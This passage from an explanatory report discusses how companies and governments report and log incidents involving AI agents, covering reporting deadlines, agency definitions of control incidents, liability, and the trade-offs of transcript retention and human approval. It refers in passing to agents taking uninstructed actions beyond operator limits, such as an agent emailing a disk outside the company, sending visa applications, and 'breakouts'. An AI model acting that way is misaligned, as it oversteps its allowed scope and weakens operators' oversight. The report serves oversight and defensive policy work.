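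| White House demand of October 9 | Immediately | Came with no stated penalties |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Any deadline that already applies by law | Voluntary |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Even if the Philadelphia tip had met it, a 72-hour deadline starting on September 28 would have expired on October 1, shortening the 81-day delay in notice by six days.

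The EU's definition of a serious incident is also uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the attack caused no death or injury and arguably did no serious harm to property, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

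The White House made its demand through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up to coordinate AI policy. It called disclosure a national security obligation, although Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires it. The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It assigned Emil Michael, a defence official, to build a reporting system for AI companies, but didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

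The three agencies' practices are more specific about what to report. They define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The visa applications probably qualify even though nobody broke into a computer. After making any reports the law requires, companies should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA what the agent did and why. They should also give affected parties timelines and transcripts.

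"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker caused, for instance through planted text. That distinction is sensible for research, but the company often can't make it until somebody has read the transcript. Those affected need to know before then, because they have to protect their systems and keep their logs whatever the cause.

The Mitiga executive objects that the practices address AI companies and leave out the people their agents affect. He also points out that the list of things to monitor omits logins and access tokens, which deployed agents use to get into other systems. His company sells security services, but the Philadelphia police were in the position he describes. They weren't training or testing an agent, and the guidance gives them little to do.

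The practices also cover *near-misses*, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face attack show why near-misses are worth sharing. But they may not belong in a formal report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, separates formal notices to an authority from a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments. Near-misses fit more easily into the exchange.

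Companies have an obvious reason to report as little as possible. Hoefer notes that engineers elsewhere can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn what the company knew and when. In November, members of the White House task force recommended that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to an unnamed official cited in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The limit would presumably not stop private lawsuits, so companies would still have some reason to be cautious. It could also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents unless agencies reserve the protection for companies that report quickly and fully.

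An outside investigation can make a company's account more credible. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR and Redwood spent only six days at OpenAI.

NIST plans to update its incident-response handbook to cover AI and to develop guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It will also examine how logging practices should change, which could lead to an update of its log-management handbook. On December 3, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance. STL.News reports that the guidance emphasises limits on automated authority, continuing monitoring and independent testing, and that it applies to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. A company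 that lets an agent send mail without limits may therefore face more questions about its compliance if prosecutors investigate it for something else.

### The cost in privacy and speed

An agent that works in an employee's mailbox copies whatever it reads into its transcript, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI. A company that keeps every transcript for a year builds a second archive of its staff's correspondence, which could be searched by managers or stolen. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their privacy and data-minimisation duties with the agencies' demand for extensive evidence, and to do so before an incident.

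One compromise is to keep different records for different periods. A record of which run used which tool, when, and with which recipient takes up little space and contains much less personal information than a transcript. The company could keep these records for two years and full transcripts for six months. It could also require people to state a reason before opening a transcript, and log every opening.

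Under the compromise, if the supplier had complained about the disk email after a year, the short record would still have shown that run `r-5f19` sent it, but not why. The company's legal position could depend on the reason. Six months would have covered the delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but not the delay in Anthropic's January incident.

The objection about speed applies most strongly to requiring a person to approve actions. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each make 400 tool calls a day. If 5% of the calls need approval, staff must make 1,000 decisions a day, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. People who do this all day will probably stop reading what they approve. Everett Lupton, a lawyer who spoke to Live Science, recommends requiring approval only for sensitive actions, along with limited access, detailed logs and automatic stops.

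For opsbot, the sensitive actions would include writing to anyone outside the company, which its job never requires. A recipient limit on the mail server would have blocked the disk email without disrupting opsbot's normal work or requiring anyone to read its transcripts. An agent that answers customers is harder to restrict this way, so its owner has to rely more on logs and protect more of other people's correspondence.
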